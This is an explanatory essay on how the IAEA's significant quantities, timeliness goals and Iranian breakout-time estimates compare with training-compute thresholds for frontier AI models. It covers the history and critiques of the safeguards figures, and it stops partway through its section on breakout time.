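# What nuclear significant quantities and breakout times teach about AI compute thresholds

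## Nuclear safeguards and AI training: the background

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspections and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Public debate about safeguards relies on two numbers. The significant quantity is an amount of nuclear material, and breakout time is an estimate of how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Lawmakers have since adopted a measure like the significant quantity for artificial intelligence, the amount of computation used to train a model, and some writers want to add one like breakout time.

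### The treaty and the agency

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five parties qualify (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and every other party joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

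The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) summarises the treaty's terms. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept inspection of their nuclear activities. In return, they keep what the treaty calls an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and can claim the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

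Because states have a right to peaceful use of nuclear technology, a non-nuclear-weapon state may lawfully own a plant that makes fuel for power stations, even though the same plant can make material for weapons. Owning one doesn't prove that the state is seeking weapons, so somebody has to keep checking what the state does with it.

That job fell to the IAEA, which is older than the treaty. Its statute entered into force in 1957 and gave it the tasks of spreading the benefits of atomic energy and ensuring, as far as it could, that its own assistance served no military purpose. The NPT then required each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in force on 30 June 2025.

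### What inspectors may and may not see

The usual safeguards agreement, known as a comprehensive safeguards agreement, covers all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in a state's peaceful nuclear activities, whether or not the state has declared it. Most of the work is bookkeeping. The state first reports everything it holds. Plant operators then divide their sites into accounting areas, measure what enters and leaves each one, and take stock at intervals. They record the difference between the books and the stock as "material unaccounted for" and test it against the known uncertainty of their measurements. Inspectors check the records, take their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell whether anything moved between visits.

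In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, routine inspections are limited to "strategic points", the places through which nuclear material should flow. The agency normally gives the state at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice for the rest, although it may make some routine visits unannounced. A state can refuse a particular inspector. If the agency finds the state's information inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, but it must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to visit additional places.

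These limits made more sense when people assumed that the danger lay in declared plants. The discovery in the 1990s of undeclared material and activities in states that already had comprehensive agreements showed that this assumption was wrong. The agency's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which a state may adopt on top of its agreement. Under a protocol, the state supplies information on every stage from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and inspectors can visit a wider range of places, sometimes at two hours' notice.

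The protocol lets the agency draw a stronger conclusion about a state. In its report on 2024, the IAEA counted 182 states with comprehensive agreements, of which 137 also had a protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of the 137. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. Even the stronger conclusion is not proof. The agency says it provides "credible assurances", since absolute assurance is impossible.

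Some nuclear materials and activities fall partly or wholly outside safeguards. Ore in a mine is not subject to accounting. A state may, by arrangement with the IAEA, withdraw material from safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose such as submarine propulsion. Comprehensive safeguards agreements are meant to verify that nuclear material does not go into explosives, so they mostly do not cover workshops that handle no such material. The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to have safeguards agreements, but the Arms Control Association notes that all five have signed voluntary ones, under which the IAEA may apply safeguards at selected civilian sites.

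Iran is a current example of what happens when nuclear inspectors lose access. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and a year later inspectors had still not returned to the damaged ones (Stephanie Liechtenstein, Associated Press, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear sites*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could no longer say what had happened to the country's most sensitive uranium. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that inspectors would first check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Tim Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

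In September the agency's board referred the dispute with Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026). By November Iranian members of parliament were debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A party may withdraw from the treaty on three months' notice.

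### Fissile material and the enrichment levels

Significant quantities and breakout times both concern fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction because neutrons of any speed, even slow ones, can split its atoms. The two fissile materials that matter most for policy are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. The number after each name identifies the isotope, a variety of the element with a particular number of neutrons.

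Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. Nuclear reactors produce it from uranium, and it stays in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until someone separates it chemically. The agency classes nearly all plutonium as "direct use" material, meaning it could be used in an explosive without enrichment.

Uranium is common, but only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the fissile isotope uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, and the enrichment percentages in news reports refer to that share.

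Fuel for most power reactors contains about 4 percent uranium-235. At 20 percent, the IAEA reclassifies uranium from low enriched to high enriched, and from indirect use (it would need more processing before it could serve in a weapon) to direct use. This threshold is a convention and doesn't mark a physical change in the uranium, but inspectors and diplomats have organised a good deal around it. Officials usually use "weapons-grade" to mean about 90 percent.

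The remaining level, 60 percent, is prominent because of Iran. The IAEA estimates that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent before the 2025 attacks. Liechtenstein calls that "a short, technical step" from weapons-grade, although 60 percent is only about two-thirds of the weapons-grade percentage. The percentage describes the material's composition but is a poor guide to how much work remains.

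### How a frontier AI model comes about

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time. Nearly all are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to such a model. Skilled people combine these inputs to build it.

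Developers first choose a network design and a body of data, much of it text from the internet. The network's weights are numbers that start out more or less random. During the training run, the network repeatedly guesses the next "token" in a text (roughly a short word or part of one), and a program measures how wrong the guess was and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The cycle repeats over trillions of tokens, often on thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers, or reward it for results that people or automatic checks approve. The result is a file containing the finished weights.

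Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. (A similar abbreviation, FLOPS or FLOP/s, means operations per second and describes how fast a chip works. The two are easy to confuse.) For the standard kind of language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

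training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Two of the six operations come from running a token through the network, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Union uses 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, as a legal threshold for AI training. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second, they would need about 40 million years to do that many. One chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would take nearly 800 years, and ten thousand such chips would take about a month. This is why training at that scale has been limited to organisations with a great deal of money and a large data centre.

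Running the finished model is called inference, and each use takes far less compute than training. It requires only the first two of the six operations, and only for the tokens being processed. An exchange of a thousand tokens with the model in the example takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 30 billion such exchanges would use as much compute as the training run did. This difference matters for policy because training is one large event in an identifiable place, while inference consists of many small uses, with many copies of the same weights running at once.

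The division between training and inference is less clear than it was, because inference now contributes to capability, which used to come mainly from the initial training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites models that gain ability by computing for longer before they answer, and the growing use of one model's output as training data for another.

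After training, a developer can keep a model closed by holding the weights on servers it controls, where customers send requests and receive answers. It can instead release an open-weight model by publishing the weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and train further. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall copies that other people hold.

### Why regulators count inputs

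Nuclear and AI regulators cannot measure in advance whether a government will build a bomb or whether a model still in training will help someone carry out an attack. So they use measurable proxies, such as kilograms of uranium-235 for nuclear weapons and FLOP of training compute for AI.

The safeguards system already limits routine inspections based partly on how much nuclear material a plant handles. Under the standard agreement, a plant can receive at most one routine inspection a year if it neither holds more than five "effective kilograms" nor processes more than that in a year. This unit gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. Plants above the threshold can receive more inspections, up to a limit that depends on the type of plant and the amount and kind of material.

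Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the AI input best suited to this treatment. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, and one person's use of them takes nothing from anyone else. Chips, however, are physical objects that a supplier can withhold. Large clusters are hard to overlook because of their size and power consumption, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making chips. Erben and colleagues add that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins and knows it before release, when nobody can yet say what the model will do in the world. They also note that outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing trade secrets.

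Compute can become a less reliable proxy for AI capability over time. Erben and colleagues concede that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release, and they recommend regular review.

Measuring an amount also leaves less room for disagreement than estimating a time. Once an official sets a threshold amount, an inspector or auditor reports whether the measured quantity is above or below it. Two careful people should get nearly the same answer, even if both think the threshold is in the wrong place. Breakout time is a forecast, and so is its proposed AI counterpart, capability latency, which is the estimated time an actor would need to get from the AI it now has to a named dangerous capability. Both depend on assumptions about what the actor already has and what it would do next,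 so two careful people can reach very different estimates without either having made a mistake.

Some lessons from the nuclear numbers may apply to thresholds of training compute, and some to estimates of how soon someone could build dangerous AI. Which ones apply depends partly on how closely compute resembles uranium in the ways that made counting uranium useful, and also on what governments do with a number once they have it.

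## The significant quantity and timely detection

IAEA inspectors plan their checks around the significant quantity, an amount of nuclear material fixed in kilograms or tonnes for each kind. They try to ensure that no state could take that much out of peaceful use without their noticing in time. The figures date from the 1970s and have hardly changed. Specialists still argue about whether they are the right size, although the best-known failure of safeguards, in Iraq, had little to do with their size.

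### Definition and values

The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figures allow for unavoidable losses in converting and working the material, and they differ between direct-use and indirect-use material.

| Class | Material | Significant quantity |
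|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Plutonium (containing less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Direct use | Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
| Direct use | High enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Indirect use | Uranium below 20 percent uranium-235, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 t of natural uranium, or 20 t of depleted uranium |
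| Indirect use | Thorium | 20 t of thorium |

The table includes thorium because reactors can make uranium-233, a fissile isotope, from it. Depleted uranium is the uranium left after enrichment has removed much of the uranium-235. The condition on plutonium excludes very little, because a state may ask the agency to exempt plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, and hardly any plutonium meets that threshold.

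For enriched uranium, the table counts only the uranium-235 in the material. A batch of 125 kilograms at 20 percent enrichment contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity. At 19.9 percent, the same 125 kilograms falls into the lower class and counts as about a third of a significant quantity. The uranium is almost identical, so the jump comes from the classification, and much of the argument about the values concerns this jump.

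Commentators sometimes copy the table wrongly. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (George Moore, 2025), an otherwise careful explanation of the concept, lists uranium-233 in both places where the agency's table lists uranium-235.

### What people mistake it for

Moore wrote his article because specialists keep misdescribing the significant quantity. Some call it the minimum amount needed for a bomb, and others call it the approximate amount in one. Moore says both descriptions are incorrect. He quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, who had written a month earlier that people commonly understand it as enough for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb. Moore suspects that Lyman was only simplifying.

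The agency defines a significant quantity as the amount of nuclear material at which it no longer rules out the possibility that a state could build a bomb. This doesn't imply that a state with less could not build one, or that a state with exactly this much could.

A significant quantity also differs from a critical mass, which is the amount of material that can just sustain a chain reaction in a given arrangement. Nobody can measure a significant quantity the way physicists can measure a critical mass, because it depends partly on a judgement about how much waste to allow for and what sort of bomb-maker to worry about. *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012), by three specialists at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that a panel of experts recommended the 25-kilogram figure for uranium to the agency and included an allowance for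 processing losses. Beyond that, the three had seen no discussion of what kind of device the panel had in mind.

The significant quantity is also not a legal limit, and the NPT contains no such figure. A state may lawfully own many significant quantities of plutonium as long as it keeps them under safeguards. A state that took half a significant quantity for a weapon would still be breaking its safeguards agreement, because the IAEA's definition of diversion mentions no minimum amount. The IAEA also states in the foreword to its glossary that the glossary has "no legal status" and that negotiators should not use it to settle disputes over what an agreement means. The standard safeguards agreement's limits on routine inspections use a different unit, the effective kilogram.

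Politicians and journalists nevertheless like to convert kilograms into bombs, and Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues collected some examples. In 2012 *The Economist* paraphrased an Israeli intelligence chief as saying that Iran's 100 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium would be enough for up to four weapons if enriched to 90 percent. The three authors pointed out that this stock contained 20 kilograms of uranium-235, less than one significant quantity.

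Their other example was a White House announcement that more than 400 kilograms of high enriched uranium, "enough for 16 nuclear bombs", had been removed from over ten countries. The figure of 16 evidently came from dividing 400 by 25. But the 25 kilograms in the table refers to uranium-235, and some of this material was only 30 or 40 percent enriched. If the average was 36 percent, the shipments held as little as 144 kilograms of uranium-235, or fewer than six significant quantities.

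Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues would go further and count in effective kilograms, which are the weight of the uranium multiplied by the square of its enrichment. That gives about 52 effective kilograms, or two significant quantities. This step mixes two of the agency's units, since the official table doesn't weight uranium that way. The same uranium can therefore count as sixteen bombs, six or two, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which method produced it.

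### How the agency got its figures

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for the NPT states its objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. Its drafters did not specify how much material was significant or how soon detection had to come to be timely. According to Thomas Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), they left that to the agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts.

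Cochran, a physicist at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, says the panel worked on the problem for several years. It decided that four things needed numbers: the amount, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability that they would detect it, and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it gave the agency its estimates, which it described as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements. The agency accepted them on those terms.

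The United States arrived at its own figures in the same year by a less orderly process, according to a declassified memorandum. In *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles* (Shea and Smith, 1978), two senior officials of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian nuclear regulator, explained to their commissioners how the State Department had come to send a cable setting out numerical goals for IAEA safeguards.

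An informal group from several departments had been discussing such goals to advise the American member of the IAEA's panel. Officials wanted to send a statement of the government's position before the panel met on 28 September 1977, but missed the date. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then circulated a draft, and the drafters accepted some of the NRC's suggestions but not several major ones. At a meeting on 7 October, NRC staff proposed a report to support the numbers. The others thought there was no time, because talks with the IAEA and with Euratom, the European nuclear authority, were about to begin. The State Department cabled the statement on 23 October, two days before those talks, without the NRC's clearance.

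Its values were 8 kilograms of plutonium, 8 kilograms of uranium-233, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in more highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, and 20 tonnes of thorium. All match today's table. Shea and Smith told their commissioners that nobody had done a formal study to set the criteria or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another.

Some of the figures seem to have been chosen for convenience. The State Department would have accepted 100 kilograms instead of 75. It also capped the total weight of low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium at 20 tonnes, a figure it took from an existing limit on how much of a state's depleted uranium could be exempted from safeguards.

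The cable's influence on the IAEA's table is unclear, because it went out after the panel's September meeting and the panel may already have had the same figures from another source. Still, the most detailed published record of anyone proposing these values shows that the officials involved had done no study.

The State Department presented the values as targets, not necessarily ones inspectors could already meet. It argued that the agency should not relax a goal merely because its present methods fell short, since the shortfall would show how much more money and research safeguards needed. The NRC's staff agreed that a goal should be a target, but they wanted some evidence that inspectors could reach it within a reasonable time. They thought 8 kilograms of plutonium might be unachievable in any country with a large reprocessing plant (which separates plutonium from used fuel), and they feared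 that an impractical number would discredit the idea of setting a number at all.

The staff also worried that someone might take a goal of 8 kilograms to mean that losing 7 was of no concern. They insisted that governments should not treat the goals as tolerable losses, and that a state that repeatedly took smaller amounts would also be a matter for safeguards.

### How amounts and times set the inspectors' timetable

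To decide when inspectors should come, the agency needs both an amount of material and an estimate of how quickly a state could use it. It calls this estimate the conversion time, meaning the time needed to turn a given kind of material into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive.

The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the device's non-nuclear parts. It also leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. Conversion time therefore covers different work from breakout time, which ends once a state has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

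The agency derived its timeliness goals from the conversion times. These goals are the periods within which inspectors aim to detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity. Cochran quotes the goals from the glossary edition current in 2005.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
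| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

A store of separated plutonium therefore needs some kind of check about once a month, a pond of used reactor fuel about every three months, and a plant that handles only low enriched uranium about once a year.

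The agency's inspection goal for a plant has two components, quantity and timeliness. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must do enough to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year. This covers a state that takes material little by little. To meet the timeliness component, they must check often enough during the period to conclude that nobody has taken a significant quantity all at once. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, notes in FDD (2017) that the agency in practice emphasizes the quantity component more when it evaluates a year's work, because that component matters more for its conclusion about a state.

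Neither component offers certainty, so the planners also had to choose probabilities. In its 1977 cable, the State Department proposed a 95 to 99 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium or more highly enriched uranium within a year, and a 90 percent chance for the other materials. It also wanted a false alarm rate of 1 to 5 percent. These aims conflict because measurements always contain some error, and an inspector who treats every small discrepancy as suspicious will catch more real losses but also accuse more innocent operators. At a 5 percent rate, an agency that balanced the accounts of a hundred areas where nothing was wrong would still raise about five false alarms. Shea and Smith's staff warned that some of the proposed combinations might be "virtually impossible".

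Inspectors aim to visit often enough that a state could not divert a significant quantity between visits, so changing that quantity affects the whole inspectorate's schedule. In Moore's example, if the agency lowered the value for plutonium from 8 kilograms to 4, it would have to inspect about twice as often.

The doubling is a rule of thumb that fits best where the timetable depends on how fast a plant can produce or accumulate material, since half the amount would then build up in half the time. At a store that already holds hundreds of kilograms, the one-month goal follows from the conversion time. Inspectors would not have to return sooner just because the significant quantity was smaller, but they would have to check the contents more closely to notice a smaller loss. Either way, the agency would need more inspectors, more equipment or both.

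Cochran considers 7 to 10 days a reasonable estimate for turning metal into weapon parts, but he finds it puzzling that the IAEA allows itself a month to detect that the metal is missing. On the agency's own assumptions, a state could finish the parts before the inspectors were due. The State Department had wanted surveillance that could detect such a removal within a week, but the NRC's staff doubted that inspectors could manage this under the existing agreements.

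Cochran adds that even a month would be too short to help diplomats much. After inspectors notice a loss, the agency's staff must write a report for its board, the board must report to the UN Security Council, and governments must agree on what to do. A few weeks would not be enough for the reporting, let alone for pressure on the state to work. He also notes that inspections are less frequent than the goals imply because the agency has limited resources and member states resist them.

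"Timely" in this system therefore refers only to the interval between a loss and its detection. The calculation does not include the time anyone would need to respond.

### Whether the values are too high

Most critics of the significant quantities think they are too large. In August 1994 Cochran's organisation, the NRDC, asked the IAEA to cut the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to an eighth, calling them "outdated, technically erroneous, and even dangerous". It made the request then because officials had recently seized kilogram quantities of stolen Russian nuclear material on the black market. The NRDC also pointed to persistent reports of large accounting discrepancies at civilian plutonium plants. It added that journalists and policymakers used the same values to judge whether a country or a terrorist group could build a bomb, so an error would mislead many people besides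 inspectors. Cochran repeated the proposal in 2005.

Moore reports that the US Department of Energy also uses a lower figure than the IAEA, 4 kilograms of plutonium instead of 8. This is a little awkward for anyone who defends 8 kilograms as a technical finding, because the United States itself proposed that figure in 1977. But it doesn't prove the IAEA wrong, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues accept that the NRDC's criticism is convincing in at least some contexts, and add that an established nuclear power and a terrorist group would need different amounts.

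In a 2016 *Nonproliferation Review* article that Moore cites, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the IAEA's values with the categories that various national regulators use. They concluded that the present values could leave some materials under-regulated and subject others to disproportionately tight accounting. They proposed changes meant to make safeguards more effective and reduce costs, but acknowledged that changes would have drawbacks. If they are right, a uniform cut like the one the NRDC wanted would fix only part of the problem.

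The NRC's staff had noticed an inconsistency of this sort in 1978. A state could use 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium directly in an explosive, but it could not use any quantity of low enriched uranium that way. Yet the figure for low enriched uranium was only three times the figure for high enriched uranium. The staff concluded that either the figure for high enriched uranium was too high or the figure for low enriched uranium was too low, but did not say which.

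Replies to the critics are mostly about the cost of a change. Moore describes the IAEA as chronically underfunded and expects that a lower value would have a "huge impact" on the cost of safeguards. Member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, and those with large nuclear industries would have to accept them. Any proposal to change the number therefore becomes a political dispute about budgets, whatever its technical merits. Moore still writes that if a state could divert enough for a weapon without reaching the current value, there is arguably a "hole" in the system, which governments need to recognise and keep under review.

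Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues defend the significant quantity as useful despite its flaws. Governments have agreed on it, and people can refer to it without first settling how skilled a particular state or group is. An official can also cite it without getting an intelligence estimate cleared for publication. This is a good argument for having an agreed number, but a weaker one for setting it at 8 kilograms, since governments could agree on 4 instead.

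A lower goal also raises the problem that worried the NRC's staff. If inspectors at a large plutonium plant cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms, they would also miss a goal of one or even 4 kilograms. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the goal. The advisory panel meant its figures as guidelines. Marvin Miller, whose work *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits, thought it reasonable to treat them as performance criteria, which safeguards must meet to count as effective. He believed this would protect the credibility of the international system and encourage states to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by insiders at their plants.

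Miller sees a goal that inspectors cannot meet as evidence that safeguards do not work at that kind of plant, while the panel sees it as a reason to plan better. The State Department's position in 1977 was somewhere in between, since it wanted demanding goals so that the gap between them and what inspectors could achieve would be visible.

The critics seem to have the stronger technical argument. The case for keeping 8 and 25 kilograms depends on money, political agreement and what inspectors can measure, none of which shows that a smaller amount would be harmless. These considerations do help explain why the table has lasted. Lyman notes that the IAEA's first glossary, in 1980, already gave 25 and 75 kilograms for the two classes of uranium, and all the values in the 2022 edition match those in an earlier edition.

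### Uranium just below 20 percent

The 20 percent boundary has become more important because of a new reactor fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors use fuel below 5 percent, but many of the small reactors now under development would run on HALEU. HALEU counts as indirect-use material, so its significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the same as for ordinary reactor fuel.

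Lyman argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2025 that reactors using such fuel urgently need an international review. His evidence was the declassified NRC document with the State Department's cable, in which the department proposed drawing the line between the two classes of uranium at 10 percent. It was prepared to accept 20 percent, although it understood that the IAEA had practical problems in making distinctions at that level. It did not want a separate class for uranium between 10 and 20 percent. Under the American proposal, HALEU would have fallen in the stricter class, with a significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

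The cable is good evidence that the 20 percent line was a choice and that officials seriously considered another, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous HALEU is. The NRC's staff complained at the time that the State Department had given no rationale for preferring 10 percent. They recommended 20 percent, which the United States already used in its domestic safeguards.

Lyman began making this argument before he had the cable. In June 2024, he and four co-authors, including the physicists Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, published an article in *Science* on the weapons potential of HALEU. In a conference paper, *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) notes that the individual projects developers are planning would need from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes. He believes nobody has adequately considered what that would mean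 for proliferation and nuclear terrorism.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, replied to the *Science* article with its *Open letter to Science*. It pointed out that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for more than 60 years without any evidence that anyone tried to divert it. It also objected to what it took to be the article's implied recommendation that the United States lower the enrichment limit for commercial fuel on its own. The society argued that governments had developed the existing safeguards together over decades, and that one country should not in effect decide international policy for the rest.

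The society's objection to unilateral change is fair, but it concerns who should move the line rather than where the line should be. The safety record it cites is less reassuring than it sounds because it comes from research reactors. Critics are worried about a fleet of power reactors, which would require much larger stocks of fuel.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that deals with nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, noted that all the articles in the exchange, on both sides, recommended that it evaluate the risk. In January 2025 its head, Jill Hruby, announced that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a note from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM). Hruby listed the type of reactor and the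 enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel as important factors in the risk. The IAEA's table accounts for enrichment only by dividing uranium into two classes, and for quantity only by the amount of uranium-235.

### Iraq and the material nobody declared

All of these arguments are about how closely to watch material that inspectors know about. The safeguards system developed around such material. In *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (2020), the safeguards specialists Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea trace the system to the agency's first procedures, written in 1959 for a single research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. The first general rules, in 1961, applied only to items that a state had received from or through the agency. If inspectors could confirm that the fuel was still at the reactor, they could conclude that nobody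 had diverted it.

The NPT widened the coverage of safeguards, but inspectors still worked plant by plant. Bytchkov and Carlson's *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* describes how the agency put the treaty-era objective into practice. An inspector should be able to detect, in a timely manner, the diversion of one significant quantity from a given plant or other location. For each type of plant, the agency worked out every plausible way to remove that much material and designed checks to match. By the early 1990s it had set these out in a detailed document, the Safeguards Criteria, which specified the kind and frequency of checks for each type of plant. Inspectors then drew their conclusions separately for each accounting area.

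Bytchkov and Carlson identify the underlying assumption that a state that breaks its agreement will leave signs, either physical ones or inconsistencies in its records, and that inspectors ought to be able to find them. If inspectors find none, they may conclude that the state is complying, but this reasoning is sound only if they are looking where the signs would be.

Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the outside world discovered that Iraq had also been running an undeclared nuclear weapons programme. Changing the significant quantities would not have exposed it, because they governed the accounting for declared plants. Whether the plutonium value was 8 kilograms or 4, a state could pass every check on its declared material while working on a bomb elsewhere.

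The gap was in the agency's practice more than in its legal powers. Comprehensive agreements already covered undeclared material, so the agency had always had the right and duty to address it. But its methods were good at establishing that a declaration was correct, in that the listed material was there, and did much less to establish that it was complete, in that no material had been left out.

The IAEA set out to fix this in 1993 with its plan Programme 93+2. Some of the proposed measures fell within the agency's existing powers. Others required new legal authority from states, and these led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, which provides for wider reporting and access. In 1999 the agency drew its first "broader conclusion", the stronger finding, which covers a state's undeclared material as well as its declared material.

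Once the agency has drawn a broader conclusion about a state, having found no sign of undeclared plants, it has less reason to assume that the state could secretly turn diverted material into weapon parts within days. It may therefore accept longer detection times and do fewer routine checks at some declared plants, although the significant quantities stay the same for every state. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* describes the detection goals as unchanged but no longer universally applied.

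In 2004 the IAEA began to use the term "State-level concept" for this way of working. Under the Safeguards Criteria, it had assumed that any state might have the means to turn diverted material into a weapon, whatever the circumstances of the country. Since 2014 it has written every new plan for an individual state with those circumstances in view. It considers six factors:

- the state's type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn about it
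- its nuclear industry and related technical capabilities
- the competence of its own system for accounting for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as inspections at short notice
- how well the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience of working in the country

The agency insists that the concept gives neither side new rights or obligations, but the concept has changed the inspector's job. Bytchkov and Carlson write that before 1991 an inspector mainly needed to know the Criteria and the related procedures. Inspectors now also help analyse all the agency's safeguards-relevant information about a state, and much of that analysis produces a qualitative judgement instead of a measurement.

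The newer system still uses the significant quantity. To plan its work in a state with a comprehensive agreement, the agency maps the technically plausible routes by which that state could acquire material for a weapon. These might include diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. Each route ends when the state has one significant quantity in metal form. The agency can then set a target for its inspectors, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of that amount within a set period. The agency calls the mapping acquisition path analysis and specifies that it involves no judgement about whether the state intends to follow any of the routes.

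## Breakout time and its published estimates

Breakout time is an estimate, in weeks or months, of how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Analysts nearly always take "enough" to mean one significant quantity. *The Iran Nuclear Deal* (Samore, 2015), a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls breakout time "a technical benchmark for measuring enrichment capacity".

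Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce a significant quantity, starting from the nuclear material and equipment analysts know it has. That starting point differs between countries and can change within months. In this sense, every country has a breakout time whether or not it wants a weapon, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) points out.

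The best-known estimates concern Iran's uranium, which it enriches in gas centrifuges that spin uranium gas at high speed. Iran has never had a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel, so analysts treat the plutonium route as much slower.

### Material, bomb, arsenal and treaty

A state that reaches the end of its breakout time has a container of enriched gas. It must still complete weaponisation, which means turning the gas into metal, making and assembling the weapon's components, and fitting the weapon to a missile or another means of delivery. The Arms Control Association considers producing the material the hardest and most expensive part of building a bomb, but warns that mistaking breakout time for the time needed to build one makes the danger look more immediate than it is.

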